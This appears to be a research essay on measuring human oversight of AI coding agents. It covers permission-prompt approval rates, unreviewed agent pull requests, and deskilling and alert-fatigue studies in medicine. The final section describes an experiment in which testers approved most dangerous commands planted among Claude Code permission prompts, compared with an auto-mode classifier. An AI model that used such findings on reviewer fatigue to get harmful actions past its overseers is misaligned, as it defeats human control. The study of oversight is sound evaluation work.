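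Release dates also don't capture every change in the agent. Hua notes that a quality problem in Claude Code affected two models from 16 to 20 April 2026, just after the release of Opus 4.7. Over longer periods, users' work changes too. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. If more valuable tasks are also harder, they may offset some of the reduction in errors from a better model.

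Nobody measured oversight during the Fable 5 suspension, but a forced switch to a weaker model like that one could help separate habituation from calibration. People who calibrate their checking to the agent's reliability should check more after the switch and less when the better model returns. People who have habituated, and stopped paying attention through repetition, might not change how much they check. They might instead check more for a while because something changed, but this novelty effect should appear after both switches, while calibration should increase checking only after the first.

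### METR's sample around a release

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has data on many more users around a release. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the sample of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic chose a period that included a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after. The conversations came from people on consumer plans who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, not from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

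METR's researchers wrote a fixed set of questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation. METR received counts and descriptions of groups of similar answers, but never saw the conversations themselves.

The study was designed to measure how much time AI saves and how that changes from one generation of models to the next. According to Anthropic, Claude estimated how long tasks would have taken without AI, and METR compared those estimates with how long the tasks took using different models. Early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. Claude's estimates also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. In early December 2026, METR was still working on the full write-up.

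A sample like this could provide some evidence about oversight if the questions covered it, for instance by asking how often users corrected the agent. Most people's tenure changes little over a few weeks, so habituation would be unlikely to explain a sudden change at the release. Users' expectations of a new model, or differences in who chose to try it, could still explain the change. The design can't follow individuals, because each study draws its own random sample of conversations and the programme does not support longitudinal research.

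Time saved is also a poor proxy for oversight. METR's earlier *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) instructed the model to exclude work that the user had explicitly disapproved of. Under that rule, a user who stops objecting to bad work appears to save more time.

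## Task selection among METR's developers and among endoscopists

METR has also measured time savings directly, in a randomised experiment that it began in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because some developers had stayed out of the study and participants had left out some of their work. The experiment measured how long each task took, not whether anyone checked the AI's work. But the same problem can arise in studies of oversight, because people also choose which tasks enter most of them.

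In the study, METR paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. Developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly assigned the task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The data cover more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
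| 10 of the original developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to take part, and METR thinks this was partly because the pay was lower than the original study's $150 an hour.

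Randomisation could not correct for the withheld tasks because developers chose which tasks to submit before it took place. Suppose AI shortens 60 of a developer's 100 tasks by 10% and the other 40 by 50%, an average saving of 26%. If she withholds 30 of those 40, the average saving on the remaining 70 tasks is about 16%. Randomising those 70 tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the 16% saving, and a larger study would only make that estimate more precise.

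Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which METR had disallowed AI, and one finished none of them. This is a separate problem, because it makes the finished tasks in the two groups less comparable. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 10, and AI halves both times. The average would be 3 hours with AI and 6 without. If developers abandon four out of five of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI drops to 3.3 hours, and a saving of 50% looks like 10%. METR's analysis apparently adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, which would remove much of this error, but not the part caused by tasks that were harder than expected.

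TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and found that AI sped up work by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted saving at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. That fits METR's explanation, since developers presumably expected large savings on the withheld tasks. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it widened the gap, and reported no uncertainty intervals.

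An experiment on oversight could fail in the same way. Suppose researchers randomly decided, for each submitted task, whether the developer had to approve every action by hand. Developers would probably withhold long tasks, which bring hundreds of approval prompts, and habituation is most likely on those tasks.

### Plans, permission requests and kinds of work

Most field studies of oversight don't randomise anything, so a change in the mix of tasks directly affects the measured trend. For example, Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take individual actions, and took this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. They may well, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and someone who rejects one may just want a different approach.

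If plans make up 5% of the items a person sees, the overall approval rate is

$$0.05 \times 61\% + 0.95 \times 97\% = 95.2\%$$

If plans fall to 1% of items, the same calculation gives 96.6%. Rejections drop by about 30%, from 4.8% of items to 3.4%, although users treat plans and requests exactly as they did before.

The mix can also shift the other way. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Suppose a user gets 900 routine requests and 100 risky ones, and rejects 1% of the routine requests and 21% of the risky ones, or 3% overall. If the user adds a rule that removes two-thirds of the routine requests, they will reject 6% of the rest and will seem to have become twice as strict.

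The work itself has changed too. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model assign each session to one of nine kinds of work. The table combines some of these, and adds an invented rate at which users correct the agent:

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 | Sessions with a correction (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% | 40% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% | 20% |
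| Writing and data analysis | about 10% | about 20% | 10% |
| Everything else | about 43% | about 40% | 25% |

At these rates, the share of sessions with a correction would fall from 28% to 24% over six months without any change in how users treat each kind of work. If people in fact correct written documents more often than bug fixes, the share could rise instead.

Task mix may matter less for some measures than for others. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in different activities, and the answers varied much more between developers than between activities. A change in who uses the agent could therefore shift average autonomy more than a change in the activity. These are self-reports, though, and they cover how much autonomy people grant, not how often they object to the result.

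### Pull requests that nobody reviewed

Reviewers on GitHub also choose their tasks, because a project can merge or ignore a pull request without reviewing it. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of a further 23%, and humans visibly took part in 15.9%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving any record, so these figures probably overstate the share of pull requests that went unread.

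In projects for which Duma and colleagues also had human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones, so the figures don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five repositories in which someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on 89% of agents' pull requests and 95% of human ones. The share of pull requests that nobody reviews therefore depends heavily on which projects are in the sample, and it can change simply because new projects start using agents.

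Visible review also varies by agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 manually inspected merged pull requests had no visible exchange of feedback and no changes made by a reviewer. For Copilot, 29 of 49 had feedback or reviewer changes, compared with 1 of 167 for Codex. Pull requests with neither may still have been read, since a reviewer can approve code without commenting on it or changing it. The difference between agents helps explain why Yu and colleagues' sample of regular reviewers had 241 people for Copilot and 51 for Codex.

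Selective review can raise or lower the approval rate. Suppose half of an agent's pull requests are easy and half are hard, and reviewers approve 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. If they review everything, their approval rate is 40%. If the project starts merging the easy ones unread, the rate falls to 20%. If reviewers instead leave the hard ones unreviewed, it rises to 60%.

Reviewers report being selective. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, who said they were more willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. If reviewers apply such rules more strictly as agents' submissions pile up, the pull requests they review will get better and their approval rate will rise. Agarwal and colleagues also found that by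 early 2026 projects were merging far fewer agent pull requests without review. If the newly reviewed ones are mostly simple changes that projects used to merge unread, the approval rate will rise even though oversight has expanded.

Human-written pull requests are an awkward comparison for agent-written ones because their authors often don't need anyone's approval. In the repository of Airbyte, a data-integration tool, *Merged, Not Measured* counted third-party approvals for 17 of 162 human pull requests (10%) and 72 of 169 agent ones (43%). Human authors usually merged their own code without an approval, so the project still merged 94% of their pull requests, compared with 42% of the agent ones. The fourfold difference in approval rates therefore doesn't show that reviewers favoured agents.

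Agents' work may not always face stricter review. In a different sample, *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the same account that submitted them, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. In many of the agent cases, the submitter is presumably the developer who asked the agent for the code, and may have read it carefully before submitting it.

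### Endoscopists before and after AI

After AI was introduced, the doctors in a Polish study could not choose which patients to examine without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists, who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that randomly assigned AI by date, and the system switched on or off automatically to match. The appointment date therefore determined whether a doctor examined a patient with AI, regardless of how easy the case looked.

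Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

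The random dates make patients with and without AI comparable within the second period, but they don't make the two periods comparable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasons and a changed mix of patients as possible explanations for the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

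The mix of patients changed because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors were seeing different people but were not necessarily busier, since these examinations partly replaced screening.

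Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, which barely changed the result (the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived). By a rough calculation, changes in age and sex explain less than 1 point of the 6-point fall in the detection rate. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which suggests that the share of patients aged 60 or over fell from about 55% to 49%. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of these patients and 14.8% of younger ones, so this shift would lower the rate by about 1.3 points. The share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise the rate by about half a point.

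The reason for the examination is harder to adjust for, because it is missing from the records of 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second. Suppose that 40% of patients in the second period were of a kind the centres had not seen before. To explain the whole fall, doctors would have had to find adenomas in only 13% of them, less than half the usual rate, even after allowing for their age and sex. A smaller difference could explain part of the fall.

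In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI arrived. Either the patients had fewer adenomas, or doctors had become worse even with help, or chance played a part. The cause of the gap between 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it is also unclear. AI may add about 3 points, or doctors who are used to AI may lose 3 points when it is off. The gap may also be due to chance, since a simple confidence interval for it runs from about −2 to +7 points. A group of doctors who never used AI during the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

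The number of adenomas per patient is weak evidence of a change in the patients. Doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas in the first period and 1.92 in the second, counting only patients in whom they found at least one. If doctors had become more likely to overlook each adenoma, this average should have fallen too, to about 1.6 by a rough calculation that assumes adenomas cluster in some patients. If fewer patients had adenomas, the average could have stayed the same. But the confidence interval only just includes a fall to 1.6, so a loss of attention is still possible.

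The fall was also concentrated in a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them seen by the five women. Something particular to a few doctors or one centre could therefore have produced much of the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may have contributed to the large falls at centres that started with high rates.

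### A Norwegian trial and the published replies

In a letter about the study that the journal later published, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the fall was a reason to retreat from AI, though they did not dispute the fall itself. They argued that doctors with a reliable tool may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next, and that this is harmful only if they can no longer cope when the tool fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials with careful attention to control groups and changes over time.

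A Norwegian trial then found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. (Mori was an author of both studies.) The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The confidence interval for the last phase runs from about 23% to 31%, so a fall of up to about 5 points remains possible.

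The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, lower effort on days without AI would explain the Polish results better than forgotten skill would. But the Norwegian doctors gained up to a year and a half of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

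### Finding growths alone and overseeing AI

Neither study measured oversight itself. An endoscopist oversees the AI while it is on, by finding growths it fails to mark and dismissing its false alarms. Unassisted skill matters for oversight because a doctor who can't recognise a growth alone is unlikely to notice that the AI has missed it. Doctors also depend on that skill when the AI is unavailable.

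An endoscopist can have the skill to find growths but not use it when AI is on. Suppose the AI marks 80 of 100 growths, and an endoscopist working alone would find 70% of any set. If she keeps searching the whole screen, she will find 14 of the 20 the AI missed. If she mostly waits for its marks, she may find only 4. She would get the same score on a test without AI in both cases. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, which makes the second case plausible.

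Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. Even this would not isolate oversight, because measuring oversight requires knowing which growths the AI missed. The careful doctor and her AI together find 94 of the 100 growths. If a better system marks 90 and she finds only 4 of the remaining 10, they still find 94, but the share of the AI's misses that she catches has dropped from 70% to 40%.

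The detection rate has the same weakness as the approval rate, because it depends on how many patients have adenomas. If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means that doctors found them in 71% of those patients in the first period and 56% in the second. But the rate would have fallen just as much if doctors had kept finding them in 71% of patients who had them, and the share of patients with adenomas had dropped from 40% to about 32%.

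### Comparing like tasks

Researchers can remove a known change in task mix by comparing each kind of task with itself and then combining the results with fixed weights:

$$A_{\text{fixed}}(t) = \sum_k w_k\, a_k(t)$$

Here $a_k(t)$ is the approval rate for tasks of type $k$ at time $t$, and the weights $w_k$ are fixed. With weights of 5% for plans and 95% for permission requests, the Claude Code example gives 95.2% in both periods, which correctly shows no change.

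In the Norwegian trial, the seven inexperienced doctors' combined detection rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after it. Nearly all of this rise, which could be mistaken for lasting improvement, came from a change in who did the examinations. Three doctors who had started with low rates did very few in the last phase. If every doctor had kept exactly their original rate, the combined rate for that phase would still have been 35.8%. In Pedersen and colleagues' model, which allows for differences between doctors, the rise almost disappeared.

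Tasks with the same label can still differ. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average bug-fixing session rose by about 32% between October and April, so an analyst who compares bug fixes from those two months may be comparing small problems with large ones. Pinna and colleagues found that projects merged 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 45.6% of Devin's. Codex may have been better at fixing bugs, or Devin may have had harder bugs, stricter projects or less skilled users, and the label "fix" isn't enough to tell which.

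Finer categories help only if they don't depend on the behaviour under study. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, value, month, subject and broad type of occupation to see whether expert users succeeded more often. That is sensible for studying success, but its rating of expertise takes into account what users ask Claude to verify and whether they correct it. Comparing only sessions with the same expertise rating would therefore hold oversight partly constant, and a researcher could miss a real decline in checking.

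Reweighting cannot correct for tasks that are missing altogether. If developers withhold every task that would take 20 hours without AI, METR has no such tasks to weight more heavily. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them unusually much, and got a speedup of about 20%, but stressed that this could not truly correct for the selection. Reweighting also cannot correct for pull requests that nobody reviewed, because they have no verdicts to reweight.

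METR is considering designs that would limit how much developers select tasks. It could give everyone the same tasks, which would prevent developers from withholding the ones they most want AI for, but these tasks may not resemble their own work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would reduce task selection, but METR expects that more developers would refuse to take part and that the results would be less precise.

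## Doctors, repeated alerts and workload

A busy reviewer sees more prompts and has less time for each, so the effect of repetition is hard to separate from the effect of being busy. Studies of medical software have tried to measure the two effects separately. The software shows a doctor an alert, for example that two drugs interact or that a patient is due for a vaccination, and records whether the doctor accepts or overrides it.

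Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, which is an advantage here because fixed rules don't improve from month to month as modern AI agents do. Inattention also leads to fewer acceptances instead of more, because a careless doctor dismisses an alert, whereas a careless developer approves an agent's command.

### Busy clinicians and repeated reminders

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders but almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts therefore had almost no room to fall, so the reminders are more informative.

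The researchers tested two explanations for alert fatigue. The first, overload, predicts that clinicians accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. As a stand-in for uninformative alerts, the researchers counted repeats, alerts that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The second explanation, desensitisation, is close to habituation and predicts that acceptance of a new alert starts high and then falls.

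For overload, they used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than pure chance would allow:

$$\log E[\text{accepted}_i] = \log(\text{received}_i) + \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik}$$

Each $x_{ik}$ is a characteristic of clinician $i$, such as visits per year, and $e^{\beta_k}$ is the ratio of acceptance rates between clinicians who differ by one unit on it. The results for reminders were:

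| Measure | Median | Acceptance above the median | Acceptance below the median | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 21.8% | 20.6% | 1.01 per 100 visits (1.00–1.02) |
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 15.8% | 26.7% | 0.70 per extra reminder (0.60–0.82) |
| Repeats among reminders | 26.2% | 17.0% | 25.4% | 0.90 per 5 points (0.86–0.95) |

Workload made almost no difference to the share of reminders clinicians accepted, but those who got more reminders per visit, or more repeats, accepted a smaller share. Likewise, *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* reports that the odds of a clinician acting on the recommendation were roughly half as high with each additional alert in a visit.

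Visits per year is a crude measure of workload, though. Someone who works two frantic days a week has fewer visits than someone who works five calm ones, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used the time of day instead, in a study of 2.8 million primary care alerts. After adjustment for the alert and the clinician, the odds of a response fell by about 3% with each hour of the working day. An alert with a 15% chance of a response at 9 a.m. would therefore have about a 12% chance at 5 p.m. Growing backlogs or tiredness could explain this decline.

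The result for repeats has a different weakness, because ignoring reminders may itself cause repeats. Suppose two doctors each see 100 patients twice, and every patient is due a test. A reminder goes away if the doctor accepts it and otherwise returns at the next visit. A doctor who always accepts half of her reminders will get 150, of which 33% are repeats. One who always accepts 10% will get 190, of which 47% are repeats. The doctor who accepts fewer reminders gets a higher share of repeats and more reminders per visit, even though repetition changed neither doctor's behavior. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with each other, so their analysis can't rule this out.

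Overriding a repeated reminder can also be reasonable, because a doctor with a good reason to reject it will often still have that reason at the next visit. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it.

### Whether new reminders lost their effect

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking how 46 clinicians responded to six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, which was for flu vaccination in patients over 65. They think this happened because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues conclude that the data do not support desensitisation, although six reminders are too few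 to rule out a modest effect. They also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, found a much clearer link with past alerts. They studied one alert, which appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, across 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months. For each visit, they counted the reminders of any kind that the physician had seen in the previous 90 days and the other reminders that appeared during the same visit.

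Physicians who had seen more than 720 reminders in the previous 90 days had 0.38 times the odds of responding (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.42) of those who had seen fewer than 125. That odds ratio would lower a 50% response rate to about 28%. Having three or more competing alerts in the same visit was associated with a smaller reduction in the odds of responding (odds ratio 0.78). The results barely changed when the model included a separate baseline for each physician, which makes the comparison within-person.

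The two studies may not conflict. Ancker and colleagues asked whether a particular reminder becomes less effective over time, while Murad and colleagues asked whether seeing many reminders makes physicians respond less to any of them. The median clinician in New York received about 4,200 reminders a year, or over 1,000 every 90 days, which would put them in Murad and colleagues' highest group. If these clinicians had already stopped paying attention to reminders in general, their response to a new one would have been low from the start, rather than starting high and declining.

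However, the 90-day count combines repetition with workload, because it equals the number of visits multiplied by the number of reminders per visit. Murad and colleagues adjusted for physician and patient characteristics, but apparently not for the date. In June 2019, the average number of competing alerts per visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and responses then declined over many months. Anything else that changed for all physicians in those months could look like an effect of the reminders.

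### Responses to AI advice

More recent studies cover advice from machine learning. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed a Taiwanese hospital's system that flags prescriptions without a matching diagnosis and suggests a diagnosis. Over 2023, the share of flagged prescriptions for which physicians accepted a suggestion fell from 72% to 51%, while the number of prescriptions rose.

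The fall in acceptance may partly reflect new departments joining rather than fatigue, as the number of physicians using the system grew from 17 to 44 over the same period. Acceptance ranged from 0% in surgery, which joined in March, to 97% in ophthalmology. If the original departments had kept accepting 72% of their alerts, and newcomers who accepted 30% had come to receive half of all alerts, the average would have fallen to exactly 51%. Acceptance also levelled off from September, when the last department joined. However, paediatrics joined in August and accepted 82%, so not every newcomer lowered the average. Liu and colleagues' model of the monthly trend adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for department.

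In Nairobi, clinicians became *more* responsive to alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool at 15 clinics in which a language model checks each visit and shows a red alert for serious problems. The clinics randomly assigned 57 clinicians to use the tool and 49 to work without it. For the second group, the model ran in the background and logged the alerts it would have shown. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Over 11 weeks, this fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

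The hidden alerts make this a much better comparison than a trend in one group, because a change in the patients would have affected both groups. But the groups differed in more than repeated exposure to alerts, because the clinic network also coached clinicians who had the tool, told them how they ranked against colleagues, and made the alerts faster and more selective. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians also linked their growing trust in the tool to training and support from peers. These influences could have outweighed any habituation. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

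In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated exposure.

### Why adjusting for workload can mislead

An obvious remedy is to measure workload and adjust for it. With AI agents this can go wrong, because a person's earlier oversight affects their later workload. An agent that gets quick approvals finishes more tasks and asks for more approvals, and managers may send more work to whoever clears it fastest. The longer waits for review on GitHub could be a sign of such a growing queue. The chain is:

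many prompts in month 1 → faster approval → heavier workload in month 2 → more missed errors

Faster approval also leads directly to missed errors, because the person reads less. Approval speed therefore confounds the effect of month 2's workload on errors, since it affects both. It is also part of the effect of month 1's workload. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* calls this a "double bind". In its example, antidepressants affect a woman's later depression, which affects whether she keeps taking them.

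Suppose a company randomly assigns 2,000 reviewers to get many or few prompts in month 1. By the end of the month, 60% of those who got many prompts and 20% of those who got few approve fast. Fast approvers then have an 80% chance of a heavy workload in month 2, and the others have a 20% chance. Finally, researchers plant an error. With a light workload, fast approvers miss it 50% of the time and the others miss it 20% of the time. A heavy workload raises both rates by 10 percentage points.

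If everyone had a light month 2, the many-prompts group would miss 38% of the errors (60% of the group would miss 50%, and 40% would miss 20%) and the few-prompts group would miss 26%. The lasting effect of the extra prompts is therefore 12 points. An analyst who compares only the reviewers who had a light month 2 gets 28% and 22%, a difference of 6 points, because this comparison leaves out most fast approvers, who had a heavy month. If the analyst also adjusts for approval speed, the difference is zero, because in this example the extra prompts do harm only by making people approve faster.

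Adjustment can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose instead that half of the reviewers in each group are careless and miss 50% of errors, the other half miss 20%, and the number of prompts changes neither figure. In the few-prompts group, only the careless reviewers approve fast, while in the many-prompts group everyone does, because they have learned the keyboard shortcut. Among fast approvers, the few-prompts group therefore misses 50% of errors and the many-prompts group misses 35%, so adjusting for speed makes repeated prompts seem to reduce missed errors by 15 percentage points.

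Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, built an invented cohort of 15,000 people with the same kind of feedback. The true risk of the outcome was 66% for people never exposed and 48% for people exposed both times. The raw figures were 39% and 51%, which made a protective exposure look harmful. Ordinary adjustment gave 59% for both.

### Marginal structural models

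A marginal structural model avoids the problem by weighting people instead of holding approval speed fixed. The analyst first writes down the effects to estimate. Let $a_1$ be 1 for many prompts in month 1 and $a_2$ be 1 for a heavy workload in month 2, and let $Y^{a_1,a_2}$ be 1 if a person would miss the error under that history:

$$E[Y^{a_1,a_2}] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_1 + \beta_2 a_2$$

The model is "structural" because it describes what would happen if someone set the workload, and "marginal" because it averages over all the doctors. $\beta_1$ is the lasting effect of the extra prompts with the current workload held fixed, and $\beta_2$ is the effect of the current workload.

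Next, the analyst weights people, as with dropout. Here the probabilities are those of getting the workloads the person actually got, given their history up to then:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\Pr(A_{1i}) \times \Pr(A_{2i} \mid A_{1i}, L_i)}$$

$A_{1i}$ and $A_{2i}$ are the person's actual workloads and $L_i$ is their approval speed after month 1. Each person now stands in for similar people who had a different workload. The lottery gives everyone the same probability in month 1, so the table leaves that part out. It shows the reviewers who had a light month 2:

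| Month 1 | Approval speed | Reviewers with a light month 2 | Missed the error | Weight | Weighted reviewers | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many prompts | Fast | 120 | 60 | 5 | 600 | 300 |
| Many prompts | Careful | 320 | 64 | 1.25 | 400 | 80 |
| Few prompts | Fast | 40 | 20 | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| Few prompts | Careful | 640 | 128 | 1.25 | 800 | 160 |

Only one in five fast approvers had a light month 2, so each one who did counts five times. The weights restore each group to its original 1,000 reviewers and give the correct miss rates of 38% and 26%. Finally, the analyst fits the model to the weighted data from all 2,000 people, which gives $\beta_0 = 26\%$, $\beta_1 = 12$ points and $\beta_2 = 10$ points. In Shinozaki and Suzuki's cohort, weighting also recovers the true 66% and 48%.

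Two months give only four possible histories, each of which the analyst could estimate separately, but six months give 64. The analyst then needs a model to combine them, such as one that assumes every earlier heavy month has the same effect.

The main assumption is that, after adjusting for the measured history, no unmeasured cause of workload also affects oversight. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* names the equivalent condition as the key one for its weighted analysis. A product launch would violate this assumption by giving people more work and also making them hurry for reasons the log doesn't record. An unmeasured careless temperament is less of a problem, as long as it affects workload only through approval speed.

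The weights also have to come from an adequate model of the probability of exposure. When Shinozaki and Suzuki deliberately used a model that was too simple, the estimated effect of the first exposure shrank from 14 points to 12. As with dropout, the method works poorly when a few people have to represent many.

Studies in hospitals are more likely to meet the main assumption than studies of software projects, because an appointment book records much of a doctor's workload in advance. GitHub's records show when a reviewer gave a verdict, but not the deadlines, meetings and other work that competed for the reviewer's time.

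## Dangerous commands planted among permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command planted among permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

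They blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic published the results in the post announcing auto mode as the new default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The post describes the method in one paragraph. Software blogger Simon Willison commented the next day that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode was the better solution. He also asked for independent confirmation, but mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

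### What the 97% approval rate leaves open

In the same post, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users approve them by reflex. The approval rate can't establish this. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected nothing else would approve 99.9%. Someone who approves 97% could be catching every dangerous command or none of them, since most or all of the 3% they reject could be commands they just didn't want.

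In the earlier formula for approval, $A = 1 - pH$, the agent's error rate $p$ is usually unknown. For a planted command, $p$ is 1, so the share that people block equals the detection rate $H$. Fewer mistakes by the agent don't directly change that share, although people may look less carefully when mistakes are rare.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output at work, and call the misses "direct evidence of degraded judgement". But to show that someone's judgement has degraded, researchers also need to know how often that person caught similar errors before.

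Anthropic also didn't publish how often the testers rejected ordinary commands. Suppose they rejected 3%, as Claude Code users do. Their sensitivity, $d'$, would then have been 0.93 early in a session. If they still rejected 3% of ordinary commands after 50 prompts, $d'$ would have dropped to 0.24, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But if by then they rejected only 0.5% of ordinary commands, $d'$ would still have been 0.93, and they would have become more reluctant to reject commands but no worse at telling dangerous ones from safe ones.

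### From 17% to 5% within a session

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and the fall may not be habituation even though it looks like it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the command's position. Suppose it always appeared 30 minutes into the session. Careful testers, who clear one prompt a minute, would have seen 30 prompts by then, and hasty testers, who clear two a minute, would have seen 60. If careful testers always block 17% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always block 5%, the block rate would fall as published even though nobody's attention had changed. If 28% of testers were hasty, the overall rate would be 13.6%, which also matches the published figure.

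Choosing the position at random would fix most of this, but only testers with long sessions would see commands planted late. A tester who finishes after 40 prompts, for example, can't see a command planted at the 55th. The vendor could avoid that by giving every tester the same number of prompts.

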